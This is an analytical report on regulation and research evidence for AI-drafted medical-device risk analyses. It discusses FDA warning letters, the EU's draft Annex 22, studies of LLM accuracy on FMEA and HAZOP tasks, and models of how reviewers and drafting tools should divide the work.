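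If Purolea resumes production and uses AI for work under the manufacturing rules, FDA says an authorised human in the quality unit must review and clear "any output or recommendations" from an agent. The word "recommendations" usefully extends the duty from finished documents to advice, such as a chatbot's answer about which tests to run. But something the agent never mentioned is neither an output nor a recommendation, so the reviewer will catch the omission only if they already know what should be there.

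The letter's recommendation of an outside audit comes closer to a remedy for omissions. Because of the violations as a whole, FDA advised Purolea to engage a qualified consultant to audit its entire operation before seeking to resolve its status with the agency. Such an auditor works from the rules and the plant, and so can notice that validation is missing regardless of what the agent wrote.

Lawyers' advice after the letter focused on reviewing AI outputs. DLA Piper's *FDA warning letter highlights risks of using AI in drug manufacturing* (2026) notes that FDA does not prohibit AI in this work and recommends that a human oversee, review and approve everything the AI generates. This is sensible, but a reviewer who knew no more law than Purolea's staff could follow the advice and still ship unvalidated drugs.

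### How far the letter carries to devices

FDA's drug centre issued the letter under rules for finished pharmaceuticals, which do not apply to a company that makes only devices. If the pump maker also filled drug cartridges for its pump, it would have to consider the drug rules for that part of its business. Otherwise, the letter indicates how FDA thinks, but the pump maker's duties come from Part 820 and ISO 13485.

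The device requirement closest to covering an unreviewed document is clause 4.2.4 of ISO 13485, which requires approval before issue. The drug rule requires the quality unit to approve, whereas ISO 13485 has no such unit and lets the company authorise anyone competent. A pump maker that copied the remedy in the Purolea letter word for word might send every AI-drafted risk analysis to a quality manager, who would have to approve estimates of P2 (the probability that a hazardous situation leads to harm) that only a clinician can judge. A better rule for devices would require the people named in the risk management plan to review and clear the parts of the output they know.

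Clause 7.5.6 is the literal counterpart to process validation. It applies where a company can't or doesn't verify the result of a production process afterwards. Clause 7.1, on risk management, is more relevant to a risk analysis, because a missing hazard is a defect in risk management. Clause 7.3.9, on design changes, is also relevant. If an engineer asks a chatbot what a new alarm threshold requires, and the answer omits the possible need to notify FDA, any duty to notify still applies. Purolea's explanation did not help it, and there is no reason to expect FDA's device centre to be more lenient.

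A warning letter to a device maker could also fault the firm for failing to validate the AI agent itself, a charge FDA did not make against Purolea. Device makers have an express duty to validate the software they use in the quality system, so an investigator who found an unreviewed draft could also ask for the tool's validation record.

### Device letters since April

As of early December 2026, FDA does not seem to have published a warning letter to a device maker about AI-drafted documents. The latest batch of letters, which RAPS's *FDA warns three drugmakers for GMP issues* reported on 1 December, included only one device maker, which had marketed a product without approval.

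The absence of such letters is weak evidence that device makers are reviewing their drafts well. Purolea's letter came five months after the inspection, and FDA can take more than two months to post a letter after sending it. The agency also learned about Purolea's AI agents because the firm mentioned them. If an investigator finds a gap in a risk analysis and nobody says that a language model wrote the analysis, the letter will describe the gap without mentioning AI.

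FDA's *Koven Technologies, Inc* (2026), a letter of 21 July from the device centre, describes a gap of this kind. Koven sells handheld Doppler devices, which use ultrasound to detect blood flow. FDA had cleared one model, the Bidop 3, for non-fetal use, but its manual also listed the detection of fetal heart sounds. The contract manufacturer had added that use, and Koven could not say when. In September 2025 Koven revised the risk management report to cover the fetal use, but the new version did not evaluate any risk to the fetus.

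FDA described the missing hazards. Ultrasound can heat tissue, and fetal tissue is more vulnerable than an adult's. A user can also mistake the mother's heartbeat, or blood flow in the placenta, for the fetal heartbeat and miss signs of distress until it is too late. The report on a second model, the Bidop 7, had the same gap. That report dates from February 2020, before today's drafting tools existed, so people can also leave out a whole class of hazards without using AI.

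FDA cited Koven under clause 7.1. FDA investigators may not cite a design as unsafe, but the agency evidently will cite a risk analysis for omitting hazards. Koven's analysis of a fetal monitor left out the main patient, the fetus, which any reader could identify from the label. An investigator would need to know far more about infusion pumps to notice the missing row about the opened clamp.

The nearest device parallel to Purolea's missing review is FDA's *Linemaster Switch Corporation* (2026), a letter of 27 May to a maker of foot pedals, some of which control medical lasers. The company's risk management procedure did not define how staff should do and document the work, or who was responsible for conducting and approving it. A pump maker could receive a similar finding if its engineers draft with a chatbot while its procedure still describes a team workshop. Pharmaceutical Online's *Your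 Quality Team Is Already Using AI To Draft Compliance Documents* similarly describes the gap in informal AI use as an undocumented process step rather than unreliable output.

Neither letter mentions AI, but both come from the first inspections under the new Part 820. A third letter, to Nipro Renal Solutions, also cites clause 7.1, according to The FDA Group. Mullen and Petrikovsky (2026) report in *The QMSR is Here* that more than 20% of all observations in FDA's inspection database now fall under that clause, and they expect the agency to challenge how thorough risk files are. For a company with AI-drafted risk analyses, that trend probably matters more than the Purolea letter.

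### The EU's draft Annex 22

European regulators, by contrast, are writing a rule specifically for AI in medicines manufacturing. PIC/S's *Annex 22*, a six-page draft from July 2025, would add to the EU's guidelines on good manufacturing practice (GMP). PIC/S, an international body of medicines inspectorates, consulted on it with the European Commission. Like the Purolea letter, it concerns medicines, so even the final version would not bind a company that makes only devices.

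The draft covers AI models in "critical" applications, meaning those with a direct impact on patient safety, product quality or data integrity. It accepts only models that no longer change during use and always give the same output for the same input. Large language models usually fail the second condition, and the draft states that companies should not use them or other generative AI in critical applications. Companies may use generative AI in non-critical work, but qualified and trained staff must always be responsible for making sure that the output suits its purpose.

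It is unclear which side of that line a risk analysis would fall on, because the draft does not settle how direct an impact has to be. An AI-drafted table does not act on a patient directly, and people decide what to do with it, which suggests that it is non-critical. But the pump's alarm threshold depends on the analysis, and a missing row could lead to an injury.

The ban may be dropped. The consultation drew about 1,300 comments. In its *Submission of comments on Annex 22 Artificial Intelligence*, ISPE, an association of pharmaceutical engineers, asked regulators to allow language models in critical uses after rigorous evaluation. The European Medicines Agency then held a workshop on possible safeguards on 30 June and 1 July 2026. The questions for experts, listed in EMA's *Good manufacturing practice*, included how much human oversight a company still needs once it has technical guardrails,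 and whether there are critical decisions for which no combination of the two would be enough.

Annex 22 was still a draft in early November. The inspectors' working group planned to give the Commission a final text in the last quarter of 2026, and EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026), from a June meeting on data and AI, put publication in early 2027. Until then, the July 2025 draft is the only published version.

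ISPE also published a guide to AI in July 2025, as part of its GAMP series on computerised systems. *FDA First AI cGMP Warning Letter*, a commentary by the software vendor IntuitionLabs, mentions the guide in connection with Purolea. The guide is voluntary and adds no legal duty of review to those in the drug rules.

### Review as a process to monitor

For a device maker, the most useful part of the draft Annex 22 is its treatment of the human reviewer. Clauses 3.3 and 10.5 cover models that inform a person's decision and that the company has tested less than it otherwise would. The company must describe the person's responsibility, monitor their training and consistency "like any other manual process", and keep records. Someone may have to check every output, depending on the stakes. These clauses apply only to the models the draft covers, which exclude language models, but the draft allows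 companies to consider the same principles for non-critical generative AI.

Sachin Bhandari's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, in Pharmaceutical Online, shows why checking every output may not be enough. Bhandari, a consultant, had a client whose AI tool classified manufacturing deviations by risk, and the quality team approved each classification. When the team later compared several months of results, they saw that one site's deviations were always rated medium or low. The tool had learned from a sterile manufacturing site and looked for words such as "sterile", but this site did packaging. Some of its deviations should have been rated high, although each classification had looked plausible to the person who approved it.

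A drafting tool that tends to list only failures could have a similar blind spot. Each draft may look reasonable, and the pattern may appear only when someone compares a year's drafts. The pump maker can make that comparison whether or not Annex 22 ever applies to it.

Drapeau (2026), in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP*, reads the two clauses as requiring a company to show more about the reviewer when it can show less about the model. He argues that a company should qualify a particular person to review a particular version of a system for a particular task, and reassess when any of these changes, rather than treat anyone as "AI qualified" in general. His proposed tests ask whether the reviewer can detect a fabricated reference, an unsupported causal claim, a tool that has exceeded its intended use, or, under time pressure, an altered fact. These are all faults in what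 the tool produced, so the tests would not have revealed omissions such as the missing process validation at Purolea or the missing fetus at Koven. A device maker that adopts the idea therefore still needs the exercise with a removed hazard.

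## How accurate and complete AI-drafted risk analyses are

Language models write risk-table rows that experts often accept, but they rate risks poorly. There seems to be no published figure for the share of a medical device's hazards that the models miss.

There is little evidence on medical devices. Of the 90 papers that Gangopadhyay and colleagues sorted, 29 deal with FMEA, but the review cites only three that directly address medical-device safety. Two of these examine steps in a clinical radiotherapy workflow rather than a manufacturer's risk file. The third, published by Zhu and colleagues in *Risk Management and Healthcare Policy* in January 2026, uses a language model to build a knowledge graph that connects standards with device risks. Such a graph could supply material to a drafting tool, but building one is a different task from drafting a risk analysis. Most of the measurements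 come from cars, chemical plants, machinery and consumer products, so they apply only partly to medical devices such as infusion pumps.

### How many rows are usable

The study closest to a device maker's work is *Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* by Nair, Court and colleagues (2026). They looked for new failures in the Radiation Planning Assistant, web-based software that automatically outlines structures on a patient's scan and plans the radiation treatment. Experts had already analysed the software twice without AI, listing 68 possible failures for one type of treatment and later 290 for the wider workflow.

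Medical physicists, software developers and quality engineers, all with at least three years' experience of the software, then tried four models: ChatGPT-4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, phi4-reasoning and OpenAI's open model OSS-120B. Each person picked a model and wrote their own prompts, and some added the user manual. The models generated 190 possible failures. The team dropped 44 as vague, implausible or outside the workflow and merged 67 duplicates, which left 79, or 42%. The team also removed anything already in the earlier analyses, so all 79 were new.

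Most of the 79 failures were minor. Only three had a risk priority number above 125, the threshold from an earlier study, and all three involved a check that nobody took responsibility for. In the highest-ranked one, a user assumes that the software has done all the quality checks and skips the manual ones. The second expert analysis already included a very similar failure, in which users trusted the automated plan and left out a physics check. Nair and colleagues count theirs as new because they attribute it to unclear roles rather than to trust in automation, but the difference is slight. Two groups of hospital users in South Africa found the top failures plausible but said that local safeguards made several of them unlikely.

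The models added something that two rounds of expert work had not emphasised, but more of their rows were discarded than kept.

Judging a draft by its resemblance to an expert's can be misleading. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama and Gemini on a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), in which a team goes through a plant's pipes and vessels and asks what happens if the flow, pressure or temperature deviates. Each model worked from the same plant diagram with no human help. Every model scored above 86% for similarity to an expert's worksheet in wording and meaning, but only 19% to 37% of the scenarios were valid.

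A draft can score high on similarity by using the right vocabulary, even if its content is wrong. For the pump, "the occlusion alarm sounds too late at low flow" and "the occlusion alarm sounds too early at low flow" share nearly every word, but a late alarm leaves the patient without the drug, while an early one is a nuisance. A vendor's report that its drafts are 90% similar to expert analyses is therefore little evidence that the rows are right.

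In *How good are large language models at product risk assessment?*, Collier, Gruss and Abrahams had an older model, ChatGPT 3.5, analyse consumer products such as fire extinguishers, hammers and window blinds in November 2023. Thirteen product-safety professionals provided 24 assessments covering five products. In 71% of the assessments, they rated the accuracy of the failure list as good or better. They rated whole lists, so a list with several bad rows could still be rated good, and the figure can't be compared with the row-by-row result from the chemical plant.

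Earlier results were also mixed. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues, 2025) cites evaluations from 2023 and 2024 in which about half or fewer of a model's outputs were correct. *Safety analysis in the era of large language models* tested ChatGPT on emergency braking and electricity management. It concluded that the model might be inadequate without human intervention but could outperform experts if people designed the process carefully.

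### The largest test, with 2026 models

*SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark built from 3,000 cases that certified safety engineers had analysed in real automotive projects. Every case involves the same fault, a vehicle that produces drive force when it should not, but the situation varies. The model is given the fault, the road, the weather, the speeds and the nearby traffic, and has to describe the hazardous event and the people at risk, then rate the risk.

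The test ran nine models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, on 1,000 of the cases. Each model received three worked examples with every case. Another language model graded the written descriptions against the engineers' own, and on a sample of 180 outputs its grades agreed closely with those of certified engineers.

With the worked examples alone, all nine models scored at least 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1 for naming the people at risk. The best score for describing the chain of events that leads to the hazard was 0.200, or about 1.8 on the grader's original scale of 1 to 5. Wu and colleagues describe the models' hazard texts as often plausible. They probably are, but a plausible account of a car accelerating by itself is easy to write, and the models tended to leave out the details that made the situation dangerous.

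The equivalent for the pump would be a row about a late occlusion alarm that doesn't mention a flow rate of 1 mL per hour. The row would be accurate, and an engineer might approve it without noticing that the delay is dangerous only at low flow. The grading may explain some of the shortfall, since a model's account can be valid but differ from the engineers'. Even so, when the reasoning in the row scores this low, good writing is a poor reason to trust a draft.

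### Missing rows

Neither the automotive benchmark nor the radiotherapy study measures how often a model misses a hazard altogether. The benchmark gives each model the fault at the start. In the radiotherapy study, Nair and colleagues looked for new failures, so the 79 they found don't show how many of the 290 known failures a model would have found by itself.

Collier and colleagues asked professionals to rate completeness, and they rated it good or better in 79% of the assessments. But one of them pointed out that the list for a fire extinguisher had left out the pressure vessel, a part so critical that it needs regular inspection by a third party. A completeness rating depends on what the reader thinks of, so a reader who had not thought of the pressure vessel would have had no reason to rate the list lower.

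Using several models helps to some extent. When Collier and colleagues gave the same prompts to ChatGPT 4, Microsoft Copilot and Perplexity, each model covered somewhat different hazards, and none covered them all. Nair and colleagues' 67 duplicates, however, show how often different models and prompts produce the same idea. Models trained on much the same public text will also miss some of the same hazards. If the prompts leave out the pump's new threshold, four models are as likely as one to miss the longer delay.

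Gangopadhyay and colleagues list generic or duplicate rows, unstated assumptions, weak controls and missed rare hazards as recurring problems in studies of prompting. Missing rare hazards is a particular concern for devices because the harm can depend on an unusual combination of patient, drug and setting, and a model that generates likely text will tend to describe common combinations.

### Invented sources and weak controls

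A row in a risk analysis can name a real hazard and still rely on something the model made up. Sarchosoglou, Genitsarios and colleagues (2026), in *An AI-assisted, failure mode-based toolkit for proactive risk management in radiotherapy*, tested a GPT-4o-based assistant that could consult guidelines and incident reports. They reviewed seven answers in detail, four about controls and three about incidents. All seven were only partly correct and contained invented material.

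One question was how to prevent staff from failing to report a patient's pacemaker. The assistant suggested a standard intake form, a checklist, an alert in the patient's record, and better communication and training, all of which the reviewers considered sensible. It also gave section citations for the main radiotherapy guideline that were wrong or more specific than the source supported, even though it had access to the guideline and was instructed to prioritize it.

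The people who built the tool reviewed its answers, and they reviewed only seven. Even so, their findings contrast sharply with users' opinions. In a survey, 51 radiotherapy professionals from 11 European countries gave the assistant a median rating of 4 out of 5 for effectiveness. Users can reasonably value a tool for its ideas, but their satisfaction is not evidence that its references are real. In a risk management file, a false reference to a test report could make a control look verified when nobody has tested it.

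AI-drafted controls also have flaws unrelated to sources. In the chemical-plant study, Lee and colleagues found that the models relied heavily on procedural safeguards, which depend on people following instructions. ISO 14971 puts design changes first. A pump draft with the same tendency would include an instruction for nurses to check the clamp but omit any change to the alarm threshold.

The consumer-product drafts looked better on this measure. Collier and colleagues classified 63 of the 114 proposed controls as eliminating the hazard, 17 as guarding against it and 34 as relying on warnings or training. But the professionals found some of the controls absurd, such as building eye protection into a hammer or keeping a fire extinguisher wherever people use whiteboard markers. The number of controls in the preferred category therefore does not measure their quality. For example, "Redesign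 the line so that it cannot be blocked" would count as a design control for the pump, although nurses need to be able to clamp the line.

The same drafts mixed up failures, causes and effects. One professional objected that losing one's grip on a hammer is the failure, while a slippery handle is only one possible cause. In a device risk analysis, this kind of error can hide a gap, because a table that lists a cause as a hazard may seem to cover the hazard itself.

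### Severity and probability scores

Risk scores are the weakest part of AI drafts in every study that examined them closely. In the radiotherapy study, the models scored each failure first. The experts then scored the 79 remaining failures without reviewing the models' scores.

| Average score | Models | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | 7.3 | 4.1 |
| Occurrence | 2.8 | 3.3 |
| Detection (higher means harder to detect) | 5.4 | 2.8 |
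| Risk priority number | 110 | 36 |

Part of the gap comes from the method, because the team kept the higher score when two people's models produced the same failure with different scores. But the models also ranked the failures differently from the experts. This is the more serious problem, because a company could work with higher scores if the ranking still showed it where to start. Nair and colleagues calculated a concordance index of 0.53, which means that the models and the experts agreed on which of two failures was worse about 53% of the time. They call this modest agreement, which seems too favorable given that chance alone would produce 50%.

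The consumer-product professionals were similarly critical, rating ChatGPT's severity scores poor or fair in 54% of assessments, its likelihood scores in 70% and its detection scores in 65%. One complained that it was unclear what data the numbers were based on, and that they seemed "too severe and too common".

Newer models have not clearly solved this. In the automotive benchmark, engineers rate how severe the injury would be, how often the situation occurs and whether the people involved could still avoid the harm. A lookup table in the car industry's standard, ISO 26262, converts the three ratings into a safety level. The lowest level means ordinary quality management is enough. Wu and colleagues scored nine models by macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives rare safety levels the same weight as common ones. The best model, GPT-5.5, scored 0.261.

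Accuracy is higher, at up to 53%, but many of the cases belong to the lowest level, so a model can raise its accuracy by choosing that level often. Such a model still gets a low macro-F1 score, which weights every level equally, because it does badly on all the others.

The models did best on severity, with a top score of 0.514, and worst on whether people could avoid the harm, with 0.216. Judging whether people could avoid the harm is similar to estimating the pump's P2, which depends on whether a nurse notices the falling blood pressure in time. Both require knowing how people behave in a particular setting, which equipment descriptions rarely cover.

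Human disagreement explains little of the gap between the models and the engineers. Two engineers who independently reviewed the benchmark's cases agreed on about 90% of the entries. Agreement was easier because they were checking existing analyses, but the gap is still large.

Asking the models to write out their reasoning first made them underrate serious cases more often. With the worked examples alone, the nine models together wrongly put 14.9% of the more serious cases in the lowest level. When Wu and colleagues also asked for written reasoning, that share rose to 41.0%. For the most serious level in the benchmark, it rose from 10.8% to 39.2%. Written reasoning next to a P2 estimate is therefore no reason to accept the estimate.

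The radiotherapy models rated risks too high and the automotive models often rated them too low, so a reviewer can't correct the scores by adding or subtracting a fixed amount. For the pump, it is probably safer to leave P1 and P2 blank in the draft for the complaints specialist and the clinician to fill in.

### Which errors a reader can see

The errors differ in how much a reviewer needs to know to catch them. The examples below are illustrative.

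| Error | Example in a pump draft | Can a reader see it? |
|---|---|---|
| Generic or duplicate row | "Pump malfunction injures patient" appears beside "device failure harms patient" | Yes, from the text |
| Confused terms | The draft lists a late alarm as the harm | Yes, if the company has written down its definitions |
| Weak or impossible control | The only control is "train users" | Usually, with some engineering knowledge |
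| Unsupported cause or source | A cited test report contains no measurement of alarm delay | Only by opening the report |
| Poor score | P1 is "1 in 10,000" without any data | The lack of data is visible; the right number is not |
| Missing condition | The row on late alarms omits the low flow rate | Only to someone who knows how the alarm works |
| Missing row | Nothing covers the dose released when the nurse opens the clamp | No |

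Reviewers spend time deleting generic rows and correcting confused terms, but these errors rarely injure anyone because a competent reviewer catches them. A missing row leaves nothing on the page to correct, so reviewers can easily overlook it. As tools improve, the visible errors will probably decline first, because developers and customers can see them and complain. Reviewers may then trust a cleaner draft more than they should, because they will see fewer errors to prompt them to check the rest.

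### Time saved

No published study seems to have timed risk-analysis teams with and without a drafting tool. The closest figure is a time-efficiency rating, which averaged 4.95 out of 5 in Iyenghar (2025). *Clever Hans in the Loop?* used ChatGPT to analyse four kinds of machinery, including weaving machines and printing presses. The rating shows that the process felt fast, but it can't be converted into hours.

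The same study reports complete agreement with the established analyses in all four cases, but only after the model had revised its answers in response to an expert's feedback. An expert who already knows the right answer can lead a model to it, even unintentionally, so the result is better evidence of the expert's contribution than of the first draft's quality.

Vendors promise more. For example, the process-safety company Kenexis promises better and faster hazard and operability (HAZOP) studies in the title of *Improving HAZOP Quality and Decreasing Time Using Large Language Models*. These studies do tie up senior staff in long meetings and manual documentation, but a company should not count a vendor's promise as a measured saving in its business case.

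Generating the text costs almost nothing. In the chemical-plant study, the cheapest model produced a worksheet for about one US cent. The main expense is the work people do afterwards. If three specialists each spent five minutes on every one of Nair and colleagues' 190 proposed failures, the review would take 47.5 person-hours, more than half of it on rows that the team discarded. That total excludes any search for missing failures. Software could reduce it by merging many of the duplicates beforehand. Collier and colleagues, who combined the outputs of several models by hand, called the task "hugely burdensome".

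A drafting tool may still save time on formatting, cross-references and writing a first list. Whether it saves time overall depends on how many rows reviewers must reject and how thoroughly they search for omissions, so a team can make the tool look faster by searching less. Gangopadhyay and colleagues plan to measure the time experts spend accepting, rejecting and editing rows in device cases, which would be more informative than another satisfaction score.

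### What better models can change

Most of these results describe old models. The consumer-product survey examined ChatGPT 3.5 in 2023, and the assistant in the radiotherapy toolkit ran on GPT-4o, which dates from 2024. The newest models in Nair and colleagues' study date from 2025. Only the automotive benchmark tested models from 2026, and developers have released stronger ones since. The finding that ChatGPT confused causes with failures is therefore outdated as a reason to reject a current tool.

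Newer models probably make fewer errors of that kind. They follow formats and definitions more reliably, and a tool built on one can open a cited document and check that it contains the information cited in the row. They should also be better at keeping track of a long set of requirements and test reports. The automotive scores might improve too if the model were better prepared, since three examples show little of how a company assigns ratings.

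Other limits depend little on the model's capability, because even a stronger model lacks data the company has not recorded or supplied. Without counts of clamps left shut on low-flow lines, for example, the model's P1 is an estimate, and the record should label it as one.

Completeness is even harder to measure, because no complete list of true hazards exists for any real device. Researchers use an expert list instead. Suppose experts list 20 hazards for the pump and the draft contains 16 of them, so its measured coverage is 80%. If the pump has five more hazards that neither the experts nor the model identified, the true coverage is 16 out of 25, or 64%, but the measured coverage is still 80%.

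Expert lists of failures have gaps. Two expert analyses of the radiotherapy software missed 79 failures. Sarchosoglou and colleagues merged ten earlier studies into a database of 419 distinct failures, and users then submitted another 14, several of which were new. One was scheduling two different kinds of radiotherapy for the same patient on the same day.

If a draft contains a real hazard that the experts overlooked, a simple comparison with their list counts it as an error. Gangopadhyay and colleagues therefore recommend using expert analyses as a baseline for review rather than as perfect truth, and recording where experts disagree. They also recommend testing on unpublished or newly written cases, because a model's training data may include public examples and the model could reproduce the answers.

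A high score on such a test is still useful, because a tool that misses hazards the experts found easily is unlikely to find the difficult ones. But a perfect score would mean only that the tool found every hazard on the experts' list. If the experts had also overlooked what happens when the nurse opens the clamp, a draft that omitted it could still get a perfect score.

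## Dividing the work between the tool and the team

A team with an AI drafting tool has to decide whether its experts or the tool should list hazards first. Both miss some hazards. If they miss different ones, combining their lists helps, but much of that benefit disappears if experts who have read the draft stop looking for what it left out.

*The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) compares four ways of dividing the work and estimates how many hazards each would find. The paper is about safety engineering in general and uses a care robot as its main example, but Siddique intends it to cover medical devices too.

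### Four arrangements

In the AI-first arrangement, the tool drafts the pump's risk table, and people then correct it and add what they think is missing. Siddique considers this the usual practice.

In the independent arrangement, the tool drafts a table while the engineer, the clinician and anyone else involved write their own lists, without seeing the tool's draft or each other's work. A lead analyst then merges the lists, removes duplicates and settles conflicts. This takes the most staff time.

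In the human-first arrangement, people write their analysis and then ask the tool what they missed. The closest published example is the radiotherapy study by Nair and colleagues, in which language models added 79 minor and major failures to two earlier expert analyses.

In the clerical-only arrangement, people do all the analysis. The tool fills in the template, formats the table and checks cross-references.

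Teams reviewed other people's first drafts long before language models existed. In *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment*, a study of lung radiotherapy at a British centre, a facilitator listed 34 possible failures and sent the list to the team for scoring. When the team met, it removed two failures and added four. The facilitator's list may have been nearly complete, or the team may have had trouble thinking beyond it. The same uncertainty arises when reviewers add little to an AI draft.

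### How the model works

Siddique measures an analysis by the share of the device's hazards (safety issues) that it identifies. Siddique sets H, the chance that one person working alone finds a given hazard, at 0.85, and A, the chance that the tool finds it, at 0.65.

In the AI-first arrangement, Siddique argues, a draft weakens the reviewer's own search in four ways. The pump examples here are illustrative.

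| Effect | What happens with a pump draft | Assumed value |
|---|---|---|
| Scope framing | The draft concentrates on alarm failures, so reviewers think less about a pump that works as designed | 0.8: reviewers still consider 80% of the possible hazards |
| Attention | Reviewers spend most of their time checking the rows in front of them | 0.3: 30% of their effort goes into looking for missing rows |
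| Confidence | A reviewer thinks of the opened clamp but drops it because the tool did not list it | 0.7: reviewers keep 70% of such findings |
| Time pressure | A manager sees a draft appear in minutes and cuts the analysis from 40 hours to 24 | 0.6: reviewers have 60% of their normal time and ability |

Siddique multiplies the four values because each effect reduces what the others have left. The product, r, is the share of normal ability that a reviewer retains for finding missing hazards:

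r = 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.1008

The formula for the AI-first arrangement follows in two steps. The tool finds a hazard with probability A, and Siddique assumes that reviewers always keep it. The tool misses the hazard with probability 1 − A, and the reviewer then finds it with probability r × H. Adding the two gives:

Share found = A + (1 − A) × r × H = 0.65 + 0.35 × 0.1008 × 0.85 ≈ 0.68

If the pump had 100 hazards, the tool would find 65. A person who had not seen the tool's draft would find about 30 of the remaining 35, but a reviewer who had read it would find only 3.

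With several reviewers, a missing hazard stays missing only if they all overlook it. For k reviewers, r × H in the formula becomes 1 − (1 − r × H)^k.

The other three arrangements have their own formulas:

- **Independent:** Siddique assumes three people and a tool. Everyone, including the tool, misses 12% of hazards because of shared blind spots (0.3 × 0.4). For the other 70% in the formula, a hazard goes unnoticed only if all three people and the tool miss it separately. The result is 1 − 0.12 − 0.7 × 0.15³ × 0.35 ≈ 0.88.
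- **Human-first:** One person finds 85% of the hazards and the tool looks for the rest. Siddique reduces the tool's ability by 30% because the person's list steers it, and assumes that people accept 70% of its correct suggestions. The result is 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.65 ≈ 0.90.
- **Clerical-only:** There is a 3% chance that clerical work spills over into analysis, which would affect half the hazards. For example, a tool asked to tidy the wording might merge "late alarm" with "no alarm". The result is 0.85 × (1 − 0.03 × 0.5) ≈ 0.84.

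| Arrangement | People in the calculation | Share of hazards found | Difference from one person alone (0.85) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-first | 1 | 0.68 | −17 points |
| Independent | 3 | 0.88 | +3 points |
| Human-first | 1 | 0.90 | +5 points |
| Clerical-only | 1 | 0.84 | −1 point |

### Assumed values

Siddique chose these values as plausible illustrations and acknowledges that nobody has measured them in safety engineering. The values are broadly consistent with research on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and search less for what it missed. But 0.68 and 0.90 do not represent the measured performance of a real team. Measuring H and A exactly would also require a complete list of hazards.

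Attention has by far the largest effect on how many hazards the AI-first arrangement finds. If reading the draft did no harm, the arrangement would find 94.8% of the hazards. Scope framing, attention, confidence and time pressure lower this in turn to 88.8%, 72.1%, 70.0% and 68.0%.

The attention value, r, is probably too low. It assumes that someone who spends 30% of the time searching finds 30% of what a full search would find, but people usually find the obvious things first. If the reviewer found 60%, the AI-first result would rise to only 0.71. To match one person working alone, reviewers would have to retain about 67% of their ability. AI-first would therefore still rank low in the model over a wide range of values for r, as long as people are better than the tool at finding hazards.

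### Faults in the calculation

Siddique's break-even point for the AI-first arrangement is wrong. It is the value of A at which the arrangement finds as many hazards as one person alone, and it comes from setting the AI-first formula equal to H:

A = H × (1 − r) ÷ (1 − r × H) = 0.85 × 0.8992 ÷ 0.9143 ≈ 0.84

The paper reports a break-even point of 0.74, but with a tool that good, the AI-first formula gives only 0.76, well short of the 0.85 needed to break even. The break-even point would be 0.74 if reviewers retained half their ability, about five times the share Siddique assumes. A company that used 0.74 as its minimum standard for a drafting tool would set the standard too low.

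The comparison between the AI-first and independent arrangements is also uneven, because it gives one of them three people and the other only one. With three reviewers, AI-first rises to about 0.73. Siddique also deducts shared blind spots from the independent result but not from the 0.85 for one person alone. Applying the independent formula to different teams separates the effect of the tool from the effect of extra people:

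| Team, working separately | Share of hazards found |
|---|---|
| One person, no tool | 0.775 |
| One person and the tool | 0.843 |
| Three people, no tool | 0.878 |
| Three people and the tool | 0.879 |

Three people working separately do almost as well without the tool as with it. The tool helps a person working alone much more, adding nearly 7 points. Both results depend on the assumption that the tool has the same blind spots as the people. If it could find half the hazards that all three people overlook, it would add about 6 points to their result.

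That assumption also means the independent arrangement could not exceed 0.88 even with a perfect tool, although the merged list would include everything the tool found. The formula is therefore useless for comparing arrangements once tools become very good.

Another problem is that Siddique describes time pressure on the person's initial analysis in the human-first arrangement but leaves it out of the formula. If the company cuts time as severely as in the AI-first case, H falls to 0.51 and the result to about 0.67, slightly below the AI-first result. If the cut is only to 85% of normal, as Siddique suggests for the independent arrangement, the result is about 0.81.

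By this calculation, the human-first approach matches the 0.85 baseline only if the person has at least about 92% of the usual time. The exact figure is no more reliable than the others, but a company that asks its engineers to think first and then gives them half the usual time may gain nothing.

The model also leaves out the effect of false alarms. It counts only the real hazards found, so a tool that listed every imaginable hazard would get a perfect score. Reviewers have to read and reject the bad rows, which leaves them less time to look for missing hazards. Tired reviewers may also delete some good rows, which the AI-first formula does not account for.

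Finally, the scoring counts every hazard equally, so a list that omits the dose released by the opened clamp scores the same as one that omits a minor skin irritation. A company deciding how to divide its work should care much more about the first omission.

### Do people and tools miss the same hazards?

*Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (Radpour, 2026) makes a more optimistic calculation about AI in laboratory safety. Suppose a person finds 80% of hazards and an AI finds 70%. If their errors are independent, both miss 6% of hazards (0.2 × 0.3), so together they find 94%. If the person is tired on a night shift and finds only 50%, the same AI raises the total to 85%.

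This is Siddique's AI-first formula with r set to 1, which means the draft doesn't weaken the reviewer's search. Siddique sets r at about 0.1. Most of the difference between their results comes from r, and there seems to be no published measurement of r for medical-device risk analysis.

Radpour's best argument is that a language model does not get tired or grow used to a recurring hazard, so its errors should differ from people's. This is probably true of lapses in attention but less likely to be true of gaps in knowledge, since language models learn from documents that people wrote. If published risk tables rarely mention the dose that follows an opened clamp, a model and a newly trained engineer may both omit it.

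Radpour also recognises that human and AI errors become related when people defer to the AI. The paper recommends AI as a parallel check on human work, which is closer to the independent arrangement than to the AI-first one. Its arithmetic therefore supports using a drafting tool, but not showing experts the draft before they have thought about the device.

### The case for AI-first

The strongest practical reason to have the tool write the first draft is that teams lack time. *Testing Failure Mode and Effect Analysis* describes a six-month trial in a hospital's care of children and adolescents. Staff proposed 19 topics for analysis, completed 8, and dropped 7 because participants lacked time. A device maker can't legally skip its risk analysis, but it can do the work late or badly, and a quick draft may be better than a rushed meeting that starts from a blank table.

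Having the AI draft first can also help when people are worse at finding hazards than Siddique assumes. *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) compared 22 reported incidents with the failures listed by two hospital teams that had analysed the use of two antibiotics. The teams had identified the types of only 13 incidents (59%). Seven of the other nine were omitted doses, which the teams had left out of their analysis of how a drug reaches the patient.

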